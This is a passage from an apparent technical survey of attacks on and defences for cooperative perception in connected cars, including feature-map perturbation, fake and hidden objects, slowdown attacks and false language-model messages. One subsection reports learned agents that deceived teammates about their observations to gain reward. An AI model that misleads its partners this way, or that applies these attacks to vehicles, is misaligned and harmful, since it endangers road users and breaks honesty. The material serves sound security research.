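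Another option is to keep the two sources separate in the car's records. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2026), vehicles exchange forecasts of where other road users will go. Each vehicle stores its own forecast alongside the merged one and puts objects known only from peers in a separate category. The driving software could then treat the two categories differently or fall back on the vehicle's own forecast. On the real-world V2V4Real recordings, merging raised the share of forecasts that ended within half a metre of the true position by 1.69% for one car and 1.22% for the other.

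A stricter rule lets messages add obstacles but never remove them. The car plans around every obstacle in its own list and its peers' lists, so a message can never lead it to drive through something it has detected itself. But the car can no longer use its peers' clear view to dismiss a reflection that it mistook for another car, and it has to avoid every false obstacle that a peer reports.

Late fusion comes close to this rule because it mostly keeps the ego car's boxes. In closed-loop runs that ended in a violation, delay barely changed the number of correct detections that late fusion lost in the last ten seconds, which was 0.3 without delay and 0.1 with it. For early fusion, the number rose from 2.8 to 21.7. But delay also raised the number of new false detections in late fusion from 13.5 to 47.8.

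A car that brakes whenever any peer reports an obstacle will brake needlessly more often as the number of peers grows. Suppose each peer falsely reports an obstacle in the ego car's path in one second out of every thousand, independently of the others. The ego car then brakes needlessly about once every 17 minutes with one peer and about once every 100 seconds with ten. Hard braking is also dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time, so even this rule does not guarantee that the ego car is as safe as it would be alone.

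### A planner that asks for a second opinion

CoSel tries to get the extra caution without so many needless stops. Its planner uses only the ego car's sensors and proposes a set of possible paths and speeds, with one preferred choice. A separate network takes the detections of the ego car, roadside units and other vehicles and predicts how each object may move. For each of the planner's options, CoSel then estimates the probability of avoiding a collision:

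P = Πᵢ [(1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ Σₘ wᵢₘ sᵢₘ].

Here eᵢ is the probability that object i exists, wᵢₘ is the probability of its possible future m, and sᵢₘ is 1 if the ego car would avoid the object in that future and 0 if not. If P is at least 0.7 for the planner's preferred option, the car normally follows that option. Otherwise, it takes the most similar option that meets this threshold, usually the same path at a lower speed.

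Suppose a roadside unit reports a cyclist behind the van with an existence probability of 0.9. The cyclist, if real, crosses with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. The preferred choice leads to a collision only if the cyclist crosses, so P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the car slows down. With an existence probability of 0.4, P would be 0.76 and the car would drive on. The threshold prevents needless braking for doubtful reports, but the car may ignore a report that is true.

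In the test with 85 combinations, the planner alone scored 57.6. Checking its choices against the ego car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7. About 40% of the improvement therefore needed no communication. In another test, Li and colleagues erased all pedestrians from the ego car's sensor data in 72 staged scenarios, so that only the roadside unit could report them. The number of scenarios with a collision rose from 17 to 19 for CoSel and from 19 to 32 for CoDriving, which merges features.

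CoSel does not fully follow the add-only rule. If another connected car reports that it is standing still or about to stop, CoSel replaces its own predictions for that car with the message. The ego car may then keep its speed where it would otherwise have slowed down, so a wrong message can make it drive less cautiously. The tests also assumed perfect communication, so they don't show how CoSel would perform under the delays and pose errors that hurt the other systems.

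CoSel achieved this without stopping more often. It ended up blocked on 17 of the 85 runs, compared with 36 for its planner alone, and other road users hit it from behind 10 times instead of 17. Stricter versions drove worse because of their caution. One, which did not count braking a moment later as a safe way out, raised blocked or timed-out runs from 18 to 30 and lowered the driving score from 70.7 to 66.9. In an earlier design, a hard veto removed options in 49% of decisions, and route completion fell from 93.6% to 74.5% on the six routes tested.

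In one set of MDrive scenarios, CoSel reduced collisions with static objects from 5.7 to 0.9 per 100 cars compared with its planner alone. But collisions with vehicles rose from 5.7 to 7.0, and the number of cars that left the road rose from 6.3 to 11.5.

CARLA's driving score barely penalises needless braking. A slow journey loses no points unless the car is blocked for 180 seconds or exceeds the time limit for the route. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* therefore adds a measure that penalises unnecessary stops and slow driving on a clear road.

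## Attacks by a malicious peer

A malicious peer chooses the errors it introduces, whereas an honest peer's errors depend on where its sensor, position estimate or radio link fails. The malicious peer's messages still pass signature checks because it is an accepted participant.

### What the attacker controls

Most papers assume that the attacker has taken over one vehicle in the group and can change its sensor data, software and outgoing messages, but not other vehicles' messages. Most also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the design and all the weights of the receiver's network. The usual reason, given in *CP-uniGuard* (2025), is that every agent carries a copy of the shared network, so whoever controls one agent can read it. The paper calls white-box access the worst case.

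Papers differ in how many attackers they assume. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2023 work on fabricated data, always assume that some vehicles are honest, because controlling every car around a victim on a busy road would be impractical and expensive. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) lets the attacker control up to n − 1 of n vehicles, possibly including the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle cannot rely even on its own features.

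### The formal problem

In the notation of the first section, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ to its own message f(P₁) that solves

maximise D(g(f(E), f(P₁) + δ, f(P₂), …), y), subject to |δₖ| ≤ ε for every k.

Here y is the result the receiver would get from the honest message, and D measures how far the new result is from y. δₖ is the change to the k-th number in the feature map, and ε is the largest change allowed. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang et al., 2021) introduced this problem for shared feature maps and set ε to 0.1.

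Small changes to feature values can have a large effect on a detector's score if they all push it in the same direction. Suppose the score is the sum of 64 feature values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. If the attacker changes every value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 64 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.2. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.4. In the experiments, random noise within the same limit had no effect on detection.

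### Why feature maps are hard to inspect

A receiver can check a LiDAR point cloud against physical rules. The beams leave the sensor at known angles, and a solid object must block whatever is behind it. Nobody has comparable rules for feature maps. Zhang and colleagues kept their falsified features within the range of normal values but saw no need to keep the changes small, because the values have no explicit spatial meaning that an anomaly detector could check.

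Comparing whole maps does not help much either, because an honest peer sees different things from the ego agent and their maps should differ. The falsified area can also be tiny. In their 2026 paper on small shifts, Zhang and colleagues changed where one vehicle appeared to be by altering about 50 of roughly 140,000 places on the map, or less than 0.04%.

### One attacker against V2VNet

Tu and colleagues tested their attack on V2VNet using simulated LiDAR data, with one malicious car in each scene. The table shows AP@0.7 before and after the attack. The agent counts include the attacker and the victim.

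| Fusion rule | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the maps | 82.09 → 0.90 | 89.25 → 12.93 | 92.43 → 41.77 |
| V2VNet, mean of the messages | 82.19 → 7.55 | 89.93 → 52.31 | 92.94 → 76.18 |
| V2VNet, median | 82.11 → 12.80 | 87.12 → 67.70 | 90.75 → 86.30 |
| V2VNet, smoothed median | 82.19 → 21.53 | 89.67 → 61.37 | 92.49 → 84.99 |

The attack weakened as the number of honest agents grew, because the false message made up a smaller share of the average. In the original V2VNet paper, which used the same simulated data, a car without shared data scored 68.5. By that rough standard, sharing under attack did worse than a lone car with four agents, but still did better with six.

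The median limited the damage but discarded useful information when all agents were honest. With six agents, it lowered AP by 2.2 points without an attack and raised it by 10.1 points under attack. It would therefore give a higher average AP only if an attacker were present in more than about 18% of frames, or 15% with four agents. Average AP is a poor guide to safety, though, because a single successful attack can cause a crash. With two agents, the ordinary median equals the mean, so the difference in the first column probably comes from training or from how the median was implemented.

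More attackers did more damage, especially when they computed their perturbations together. With two attackers among four agents, AP fell to 28.31 if they coordinated and 39.02 if they did not. AP also varied with the total number of agents, even when the share of attackers was the same. When half the agents were malicious and coordinated, AP was 7.55 with two agents, 28.31 with four and 35.13 with six.

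### Training against the attack

Adversarial training adds newly computed perturbations to the training data so the network learns to detect objects despite them. The table shows AP@0.7 for four agents, with coordinated attackers.

| Attackers in training | No attacker in the test | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
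| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

A network trained against one attacker recovered almost completely when it faced one, but scored only 75.28 against three. Training against three attackers worked in every test and lowered the score by less than half a point when all the agents were honest.

The last figure in the table, 88.51, is surprisingly high. Three of the four agents were attackers, yet the victim still scored far above the 68.5 of a lone car, so it must have been getting useful information from them. This is possible because the limit on δ prevents any number in a map from changing by more than 0.1, which leaves the map largely genuine. An attacker who ignores the limit could replace the map entirely, and these results do not show how well the trained network would perform in that case.

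### Attacks on a network the attacker does not have

The attack had little effect when Tu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separately trained network with the same design and training data. With two agents, AP fell only from 82.19 to 81.31. Separately trained networks represent features differently, so a change aimed at one feature in the first network may alter something else in the second. The same incompatibility prevents honest peers from merging their features.

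In the next experiment, the attacker could intercept genuine messages and train the substitute network to produce similar features. This lowered AP to 72.45, still far above the 7.55 reached with white-box access.

Later work has weakened this protection. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) lowered AP@0.5 on OPV2V from about 0.91 to 0.65 for a network they had not used to prepare the attack, compared with 0.53 when they had full access.

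Methods that let different networks cooperate can also help the attacker. In HEAL's shared feature space, a falsified feature keeps its meaning when it reaches another network. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an attack prepared on one network moved a vehicle's bounding box to the intended place in 87.5% of cases when the victim used a different encoder aligned by HEAL, and in 73.3% when it used the same encoder. The victim with the different encoder may simply be more vulnerable, so the higher rate need not mean that transfer between networks strengthens an attack.

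### Adding and removing chosen objects

An attack that maximises total error is easy to notice. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced the 2021 attack on OPV2V scenes, it added an average of 56 false boxes to each frame, including many off the road or facing the wrong way. It made the intended change at a chosen location in only 14 to 22% of cases. The researchers also considered the attack unrealistic because it required every vehicle's data from the frame under attack before that data could have reached the attacker.

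The researchers' own attacks use data from earlier frames and affect one chosen place. The researchers tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim.

| What the agents share | Success at adding a vehicle | Success at removing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
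| Boxes (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attempt to add a fake vehicle counted as a success if any detected box overlapped the target area at all. The false boxes had an average IoU with the target of 0.55 for raw points and 0.46 for feature maps, so many would fail the usual test for an accurate detection, though a car may still brake for a badly placed box. Outside the target area, AP fell by less than 4 points, compared with more than 60 for the earlier attack.

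With late fusion, the attacker could add a box but could not remove one that an honest car had reported. This supports the rule from the previous section that messages may add obstacles but never delete them.

Ordinary position errors of up to 0.2 metres and delays of 100 milliseconds hardly changed the attacks' success rates, and random loss of 10% of messages lowered them by 10 to 20%. Pedestrians were easier to remove than vehicles because they return few laser points and detectors are less confident about them.

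### Trials with three real vehicles

The team also equipped three real cars with LiDAR and radios and recorded eight scenarios at MCity, a mock town for vehicle tests. They then applied the attacks to the recordings.

In one scenario, the victim was turning right at a green light while the attacker waited on another road. When the vehicles shared raw points, the attacker made a nonexistent moving vehicle appear in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped to let it pass. When they shared feature maps, the attacker made a fake obstacle appear directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

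In another scenario, the victim was pulling out of a parking space as a car approached from behind. With raw points, the attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames. The car reappeared too late, and Apollo reported a collision. With feature maps, the attack hid the car in 96% of frames. The feature-map attack took 89 milliseconds to compute on an in-vehicle computer, just within the 100 milliseconds between LiDAR sweeps.

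### Small shifts near the victim

If a malicious peer reports a nonexistent car on a road the victim can see clearly, the report contradicts the victim's own sensors. Those sensors can't contradict a false report about a blind spot, but Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that blind spots are usually too far away for an invented object to matter. In the example they examined, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. Their argument is weaker beside parked vehicles, which can hide ground very close to the victim.

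Their own attack avoids this trade-off by applying the half-metre shifts from the previous section to a real vehicle near the victim. They tested it in closed-loop driving with one victim and one malicious peer. When the attacker shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, losing an average of 11.7 km/h within a second. When the attacker shifted a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane, the victim braked later in 4 of 10 runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

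With so few runs, the rates are uncertain. The attack also needs a suitable vehicle near the victim and relies on separate tracking and prediction software. The researchers did not test driving systems that use a single network from sensors to steering.

### Making the receiver too slow

A malicious peer can also make the receiver take too long to finish a frame. Most detectors first propose many overlapping boxes, then compare them in pairs and discard duplicates. M boxes can require up to M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows roughly with the square of M.

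*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The malicious features make the receiver's network propose far more boxes, spread out so that few of them count as duplicates. For AttFusion, the attention-based network from the OPV2V paper, the attack raised the average number of proposals from 44 to 1,236 and the number of possible pairwise comparisons from 946 to about 763,000.

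The table shows the average time per frame in seconds on two graphics cards. The RTX 2080 Super was in the researchers' test vehicle, and the RTX 4090 is a faster model.

| System | 2080 Super, normal | 2080 Super, attack | 4090, normal | 4090, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 | 2.98 | 0.018 | 1.29 |
| CoAlign | 0.050 | 4.08 | 0.021 | 1.73 |
| Where2comm | 0.051 | 2.25 | 0.026 | 1.04 |
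| V2VAM | 0.042 | 1.01 | 0.023 | 0.48 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre in the time AttFusion normally takes to process data on the vehicle's card, and 41 metres in the time it takes under attack. The abstract reports delays of more than 3 seconds with a 100% success rate, but in the detailed results only CoAlign averages more than 3 seconds, and an attack counts as successful if the delay exceeds 1.5 seconds. On the faster card, only CoAlign regularly exceeded that threshold. The test used OPV2V recordings on the vehicle's computer, so it measured processing time and not the effect on driving.

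Defences against false detections did not solve this problem. After adversarial training, three of the four networks could no longer detect anything. The fourth, V2VAM, still detected objects well, but the attack added a delay of almost 19 times the network's normal processing time. ROBOSAC, which compares results from different groups of peers, restored much of the accuracy but ran the slowed detector repeatedly. With AttFusion on the faster card, this raised the added delay from 81 to 778 times the normal processing time.

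Limiting the number of proposals helped only partly. Frames could still take about 20 times longer to process, and a low limit may discard real objects in heavy traffic. A time limit on fusion might work better, with the separate single-car detector from the previous section taking over when the limit is exceeded. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that a car whose radio is jammed can already fall back on its own sensors. The separate detector would need its own computing capacity, or the attack could slow it down too.

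### False messages in plain language

Some experimental systems exchange written descriptions instead of features or boxes. A vehicle's language model might report that a cyclist is approaching from the left and that the vehicle plans to slow down. Vehicles from different manufacturers can read such messages, but any attacker can read them too, and can write a convincing false one without access to a shared feature space.

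*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of communication with four connected cars in 32 closed-loop CARLA scenarios. Its defence uses language models to check messages for harmful content, compare them with what the ego car sees, and look for contradictions between senders and over time. The table shows the driving score.

| Condition | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
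| Honest messages | 55.94 | – |
| No sharing | 34.72 | – |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | – |
| Delayed or repeated old messages | 42.30 | 46.26 |
| False content | 30.31 | 51.27 |
| False content from extra invented senders | 35.13 | 52.62 |

False content from the existing senders was the only attack that lowered the score below that of cars that shared nothing. The defence recovered about 82% of the loss. The abstract's figure of 69.15% is the improvement relative to the score under attack.

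The attack seems to have delayed cars more than it made them crash. Cars that received false content had fewer collisions than cars that did not communicate, both with vehicles (0.55 on average, against 1.04) and with pedestrians (0.45 against 0.65). But they completed only 43% of their routes, compared with 56% for cars that did not communicate.

The defence had most trouble with old messages, because their content had been true when the sender wrote it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attackers found with the share of accusations that were correct, was 33% for old messages and 62% for false content. The defence was also too slow for a moving car. The version in the driving tests, which used GPT-4.1, took 0.98 seconds, while Gao and colleagues put the requirement at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. This delay did not affect the driving scores because the simulator paused until every model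 had answered.

### Lying that no one programmed

A peer can send misleading messages even if nobody has hacked it or told it to deceive. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of simulated agents to cooperate through learned messages. They then replaced one agent with another that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team stayed unchanged.

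In one task, six agents, one of them self-interested, explored a grid and earned a reward for each cell that no agent had visited. The self-interested agent scored 103.7 when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not. The average for the others fell from 67.1 in the original team to 45.6. To interpret the messages, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct an agent's observations from them. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they had seen, while the self-interested agent's messages misrepresented where it had been.

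Across three tasks, communication raised the self-interested agent's score by 112 to 229%. It gained nothing from communicating when each side had its own area and they did not compete for cells, so the gain in these tests required competition for limited rewards. Cars also compete, for example for gaps in traffic or the right of way, so a manufacturer that trained its cars' messages only on their own travel time could create a similar incentive. This is an inference from a grid world, and nobody has shown it with collaborative perception.

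Further training let the rest of the team adapt. In the exploration task, their score recovered to 60.8 and the self-interested agent's fell to 32.9. The effect of both sides learning at the same time was left to future work.

### Some links are easier to attack than others

In a learned network, some messages can affect the receiver's decision much more than others. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, measured how sensitive each agent's decision was to each incoming message, and used this to choose which agent to attack, when, and which of its messages to alter. Their attacker alters messages sent between other agents, which signatures would prevent on the road, but the same measure indicates which peers could do the most harm if they turned malicious.

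The new attack methods outperformed existing ones in half of 30 scenarios, which combined five simple games, two kinds of message and three attack frequencies. In a small traffic junction, with attacks on about half of the time steps, altering the most sensitive messages reduced the team's reward by 8.5 points, while altering random ones reduced it by 6.2. In a larger junction, altering random messages did slightly more damage. Some attacks improved performance because the agents' original decisions had not been the best ones.

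The kind of message made a much larger difference. When up to 20 cars at the larger junction shared their raw observations, the strongest attack raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 22. When they shared learned messages, the average rose only from 0.16 to 0.67. This may be partly because the learned messages had only four possible values, and the largest permitted change moved a message no more than halfway to the nearest other value. A malicious sender could get around this limit by sending the wrong one of the four values.

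### How realistic full access is

Tu and colleagues considered the weights of a victim's network difficult to obtain in practice, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has them because it must install the network to take part. Which view is right depends on how manufacturers deploy these systems. An attacker would need to extract the network from only one car if every car ran the same one. If manufacturers kept separate networks, the attacker would have to prepare attacks on a substitute, which the more recent results show is possible but usually less effective.

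The standard messages for public roads currently carry lists of objects, so there is no shared feature network to steal. An attacker can still add false boxes to those lists, and does not need the model weights to attack cars that share raw points. In the 2023 tests, adding a vehicle to a point cloud required no access to the detector, and removing one required only the ability to run it. Keeping the weights secret would therefore mainly protect systems that share feature maps.

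The experiments also attacked open-source research systems, and commercial ones may have defences that their makers have not disclosed.

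## Detecting malicious peers by checking for agreement

An ego agent can look for attackers by comparing its detections with and without its peers' messages. Honest peers mostly confirm what the agent can see for itself, whereas an attack that maximises total error fills the result with false boxes. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) used this comparison in *Among Us* to build a defence called ROBOSAC. They adapted it from RANSAC, a standard method that fits a model to data with outliers by trying small random samples until one fits well.

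### How ROBOSAC searches for a clean group

In each frame, the ego agent first runs its detector on only its own features. It then picks s peers at random, fuses their feature maps with its own and runs the detector again. It pairs up the boxes in the two results and measures how much they differ. If the difference is within a threshold, it accepts the fused result. Otherwise, it draws another random group. After N failed trials, it uses its own detections.

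The number of trials depends on r, the share of peers that are malicious. A randomly chosen peer is honest with probability 1 − r, so all s are honest with probability (1 − r)^s. A trial fails with probability 1 − (1 − r)^s, and N independent trials all fail with that probability raised to the power N. The probability of finding at least one clean group is therefore

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − r)^s]^N.

Solving for N gives

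N = ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − (1 − r)^s], rounded up.

Suppose a fifth of the peers are malicious and the ego agent wants a 99% chance of finding five honest helpers. Each trial draws a random group of five, which has no malicious peers with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328, so a trial fails with probability 0.672. The chance that every trial fails falls to 1% at ln 0.01 / ln 0.672, or 11.6, trials, so the ego agent needs 12. To find ten honest helpers, it would need 41.

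The formula treats the choices of peers as independent, which is accurate only if there are many peers. Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC with five. If one of the five is malicious, a random group of four has a 20% chance of being clean, while the formula gives 41%. The nine trials calculated from the formula should then succeed 87% of the time instead of 99%, and the measured rate was close to that, at 89%. The ego agent can't find a group of five honest helpers in this case, however many trials it runs, because only four peers are honest.

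Each trial took 27 milliseconds on the graphics card used in the tests, and the ego agent's own detection took 17. This leaves time for about seven trials per frame at five frames per second, or three at ten frames per second. With one attacker among five peers and groups of three, the ego agent found a group without the attacker within three trials in 77% of frames. AP@0.5 was 74.8 with three trials, compared with 77.3 with seven, 63.5 for the ego agent alone and 39.7 for sharing without a defence. If the same peers stay together, the ego agent can keep using a group it has already accepted.

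Unlike adversarial training, ROBOSAC does not require advance knowledge of the attack. A network trained against PGD, a common method of computing perturbations, scored 75.6 against PGD but only 43.2 against another method, C&W. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 against PGD and 74.5 against C&W.

### Estimating how many peers are malicious

Because r is usually unknown, ROBOSAC starts from the assumption that every peer is honest. With five peers, it first tests a group of all five. If that group fails, it tries a group of four, then three, and so on. If a group of three passes, at most two peers are malicious. There may be only one, because a different group of four could still pass. ROBOSAC therefore goes back to testing groups of four until it has used up the nine trials that the formula allows for that size.

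If every peer is malicious, the search runs all 77 trials (1 + 9 + 19 + 27 + 21 for the five group sizes), which takes about two seconds of computing. The estimate was right in at least nine of ten runs for each attacker share. The method assumes the share stays constant during the search.

### Why new information looks like an attack

A simple agreement score divides the number of boxes that appear both with and without the peer's data by the number of distinct boxes in the two results. A peer is most useful when it reports objects the ego agent cannot see, but these reports also change the result most and therefore lower the score.

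| Effect of the peer's message | Boxes in both | Distinct boxes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peer adds 4 hidden objects | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Honest peer adds 14 hidden objects | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Attacker adds 1 false car in a blind spot | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Attacker erases 1 visible pedestrian | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Attacker adds 50 false boxes | 6 | 56 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.2 rejects only the crude attack in the last row. Raising it to 0.5 rejects the most helpful peer and still accepts both targeted attacks. No threshold separates the honest peers from the attackers, because the score measures how much a message changes the result, not whether the change is correct.

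ROBOSAC's tests do not reveal this problem because the attacks changed so much of the output. AP@0.5 stayed between 76.1 and 78.0 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler attack could get past their defence, but they knew of none in 2023. The half-metre shifts described in the previous section are one such attack, and Zhang and colleagues argue that checks on boxes and on features can both miss such small local changes.

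### Counting only lost and shifted boxes

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, partly avoid the problem by comparing the results asymmetrically. MADE tests each peer separately. It pairs every box the ego agent found alone with a box in the result after adding that peer, and gives each pair a loss of

max(p − p′, 0) + φ(1 − IoU).

Here p and p′ are the confidence scores before and after, and φ is 1 in the tests. If the van's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and its two boxes have an IoU of 0.9, the loss is 0.15. If the van disappears, the loss is 1.95. New boxes add nothing to the loss, so neither the honest peer that reveals 14 hidden objects nor the attacker that adds a false car in a blind spot gets a penalty.

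A second test may catch that attacker. MADE subtracts the ego agent's feature map from the fused map and passes the difference through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the differences that honest peers produce. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error suggests manipulation.

MADE then compares both losses with those from honest recordings. To calculate a p-value for each loss, it counts the honest cases with a loss at least as high, adds one, and divides by the total number of honest cases plus one. If 19 of 999 honest cases have a loss at least as high as the peer's, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. MADE uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for running two tests. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it removes the peer if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025, or if both are at most 0.05.

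MADE's false-positive target holds only while the traffic resembles the recordings of honest peers. Even then, at ten frames per second, the target allows MADE to drop an honest peer once every two seconds on average.

On simulated V2X-Sim data, MADE's average precision was 1.27% below that of a defender that knew which peers were malicious, and on the real DAIR-V2X recordings it was 0.28% below. But every DAIR-V2X scene has only one peer, which was always malicious in this test, so the defender that knew this used only the ego car's own sensors. The DAIR-V2X result therefore does not show whether MADE would have kept a helpful peer.

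### Halving the group

MADE needs a separate check for every peer, and ROBOSAC needs the proportion of attackers as an input. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a search that avoids both requirements. The ego agent splits its peers into two groups and compares each group's fused result with its own. It accepts a group that agrees and splits one that doesn't, until it has isolated the attackers. Finding one attacker among 32 peers takes ten checks, two at each of five levels, compared with 32 if each peer is checked separately.

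With five peers, halving saves neither checks nor time compared with checking each peer once. In *CP-uniGuard*, an extended version by the same team, halving needed 6.7 checks on average across four attacker shares and ROBOSAC needed 7.1, but checking each peer once always takes five. In the team's timing test with five agents, halving took 1.71 seconds and checking one by one took 1.55. Halving was more predictable than ROBOSAC, with at most 8 checks compared with up to 46.

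CP-uniGuard also scored higher under the PGD attack, with an AP@0.5 of 80.4 against ROBOSAC's 77.9. ROBOSAC's own paper reports the same 77.9, for an ego agent that used only three peers. Without attackers, the ego agent there scored about 78 with three peers and 81 with five, so the number of peers could explain CP-uniGuard's lead.

CP-uniGuard adjusts its agreement threshold while the vehicle is driving. It keeps recent agreement scores for the groups it accepted and the groups it rejected, takes a value from near one end of each list, and sets the threshold halfway between the two values. The paper states a guarantee that honest groups will rarely fail the check, but its proof uses the opposite end of each list from the one used in the formula.

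Suppose honest groups' scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, attacked groups' scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, and the permitted error rates are 5%. The formula sets the threshold at 0.49, midway between the 95th percentile of the honest scores (0.875) and the 5th percentile of the attacked scores (0.105). About 18% of honest groups would then fail. The proof requires the 5th percentile of the honest scores and the 95th percentile of the attacked scores, which would give a threshold of 0.31 and reject no honest groups. In the tests, the threshold settled near 0.4 and worked well, but the guarantee doesn't follow from the formula.

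The paper also acknowledges that attackers could coordinate to report false objects in the ego agent's blind spot, or keep their changes just small enough to pass the check. In both cases the agreement score would look normal.

### Classifying features directly

All these methods run the detector at least once more for each check. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a related system by largely the same team, avoids these extra runs. It subtracts each peer's feature map from the ego agent's and uses a trained classifier to label the difference as honest or malicious. Training pulls the honest examples towards one centre and the malicious ones towards another, to help the classifier recognise attacks that were not in its training data.

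The training and test data contained 42,200 examples from V2X-Sim, with five kinds of attack. When the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.25, the classifier caught 97.4% of malicious messages and flagged 0.09% of honest ones. With a limit of 0.1, it caught 82.1%, missing mostly the two weakest attacks, one of which was random noise. It caught at least 98.9% of the three stronger ones.

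The researchers also left out one attack at a time during training and tested the classifier on that attack. It caught 92.9% on average, with 0.22% false alarms. All the examples came from the same simulator and perception network, so the test does not show how well the classifier would work with unfamiliar roads or sensors.

This approach partly avoids the conflict between agreement and new information, because the classifier can learn that honest peers often have very different views. But it relies on traces of manipulation in the features, and a peer that falsifies its sensor data and then encodes it normally might leave none. The tests do not cover this case, because all five kinds of attack altered the features themselves.

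### Checking agreement over time

*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the weakness in earlier detectors with an attack that concentrates its changes where the victim sees poorly.

GCP first multiplies each disagreement by the ego agent's confidence at that place. In the earlier example with the parked van, the ego car's confidence was 0.95 for the van and 0.05 for the ground behind it, so the same disagreement would count 19 times as much at the van. This makes GCP less likely to penalise honest peers for reporting what is in the ego agent's blind spots, but it also reduces the penalty for false reports there.

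GCP compensates by checking the low-confidence boxes over time. It tracks each box back through up to five earlier frames, and a network trained on ordinary traffic reconstructs the path of the box's corners. The peer's suspicion score rises if the network reconstructs a path poorly or if a box has no match in the earlier frames. GCP combines this score with the confidence-weighted disagreement and applies a statistical test similar to MADE's.

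A pedestrian who has just stepped into a peer's view also has no earlier boxes, so the penalty for missing history may fall on the most urgent reports. The experiments do not measure how often this happens. An attacker could also invent an object that moves plausibly, and Tao and colleagues leave such slowly drifting attacks to future work.

### Results under the same attacks

Tao and colleagues compared most of these defences on V2X-Sim, and the table shows the AP@0.5 scores. In the first three columns, two attackers produced a quarter of all messages. In the heavier attack, three attackers produced half. The ego agent scored 64.1 alone and 80.5 with sharing and no attack.

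| Defence | PGD | C&W | Blind-area attack | Heavier blind-area attack | Frames per second under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 17.7 | 54.8 | 35.6 | – |
| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 73.9 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 27 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 76.3 | 64.0 | 51.9 | 56 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 63.6 | – |
| Voting on finished boxes | 71.2 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 64.5 | – |
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 39 |

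GCP led MADE by only about half a point against the ordinary attacks and ran more slowly. The blind-area attack made a much larger difference, bringing MADE down to the level of a lone car. The heavier version pushed MADE, ROBOSAC and CP-Guard below that level. MADE does not penalise new boxes, which probably made it especially vulnerable.

The blind-area attack lowered the score by less than a point when agents voted on finished boxes, a simple form of late fusion that keeps a box only if enough agents support it. GCP did worse with either of its two checks alone, scoring 69.2 with only the confidence-weighted comparison and 66.0 with only the check over time.

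The GCP abstract claims improvements of up to 34.69% over existing defences under blind-area attacks and 5 to 8% under other attacks, but the detailed results do not contain those figures. In those results, GCP's largest AP@0.5 lead over another defence was just under 19 points, and its lead over the best alternative under ordinary attacks was less than one point.

In separate tests on V2X-Sim, CP-Guard+ ran at 70 frames per second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC. With one attacker and a perturbation limit of 0.25, CP-Guard+ averaged 71.9 across three attacks, while MADE averaged 65.3. When the limit doubled, CP-Guard+'s lead shrank to 0.6 points.

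The two comparisons cannot be combined into one ranking. With two PGD attackers and the same perturbation limit, MADE had an AP@0.7 of 43.8 in the CP-Guard+ paper and 75.8 in the GCP paper. The attack schedules and fusion networks differed, but a gap this large suggests that the teams also ran MADE differently. Neither comparison reports detection and false-alarm rates for every method.

### Comparing with the previous frame

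*All Vehicles Can Lie* treats even the ego vehicle's data as untrusted and uses the previous frame's result as the reference. Li and colleagues had already tried this with ROBOSAC, where it raised the speed from 14 to 19 frames per second but lowered the search's success rate from 98% to 85%.

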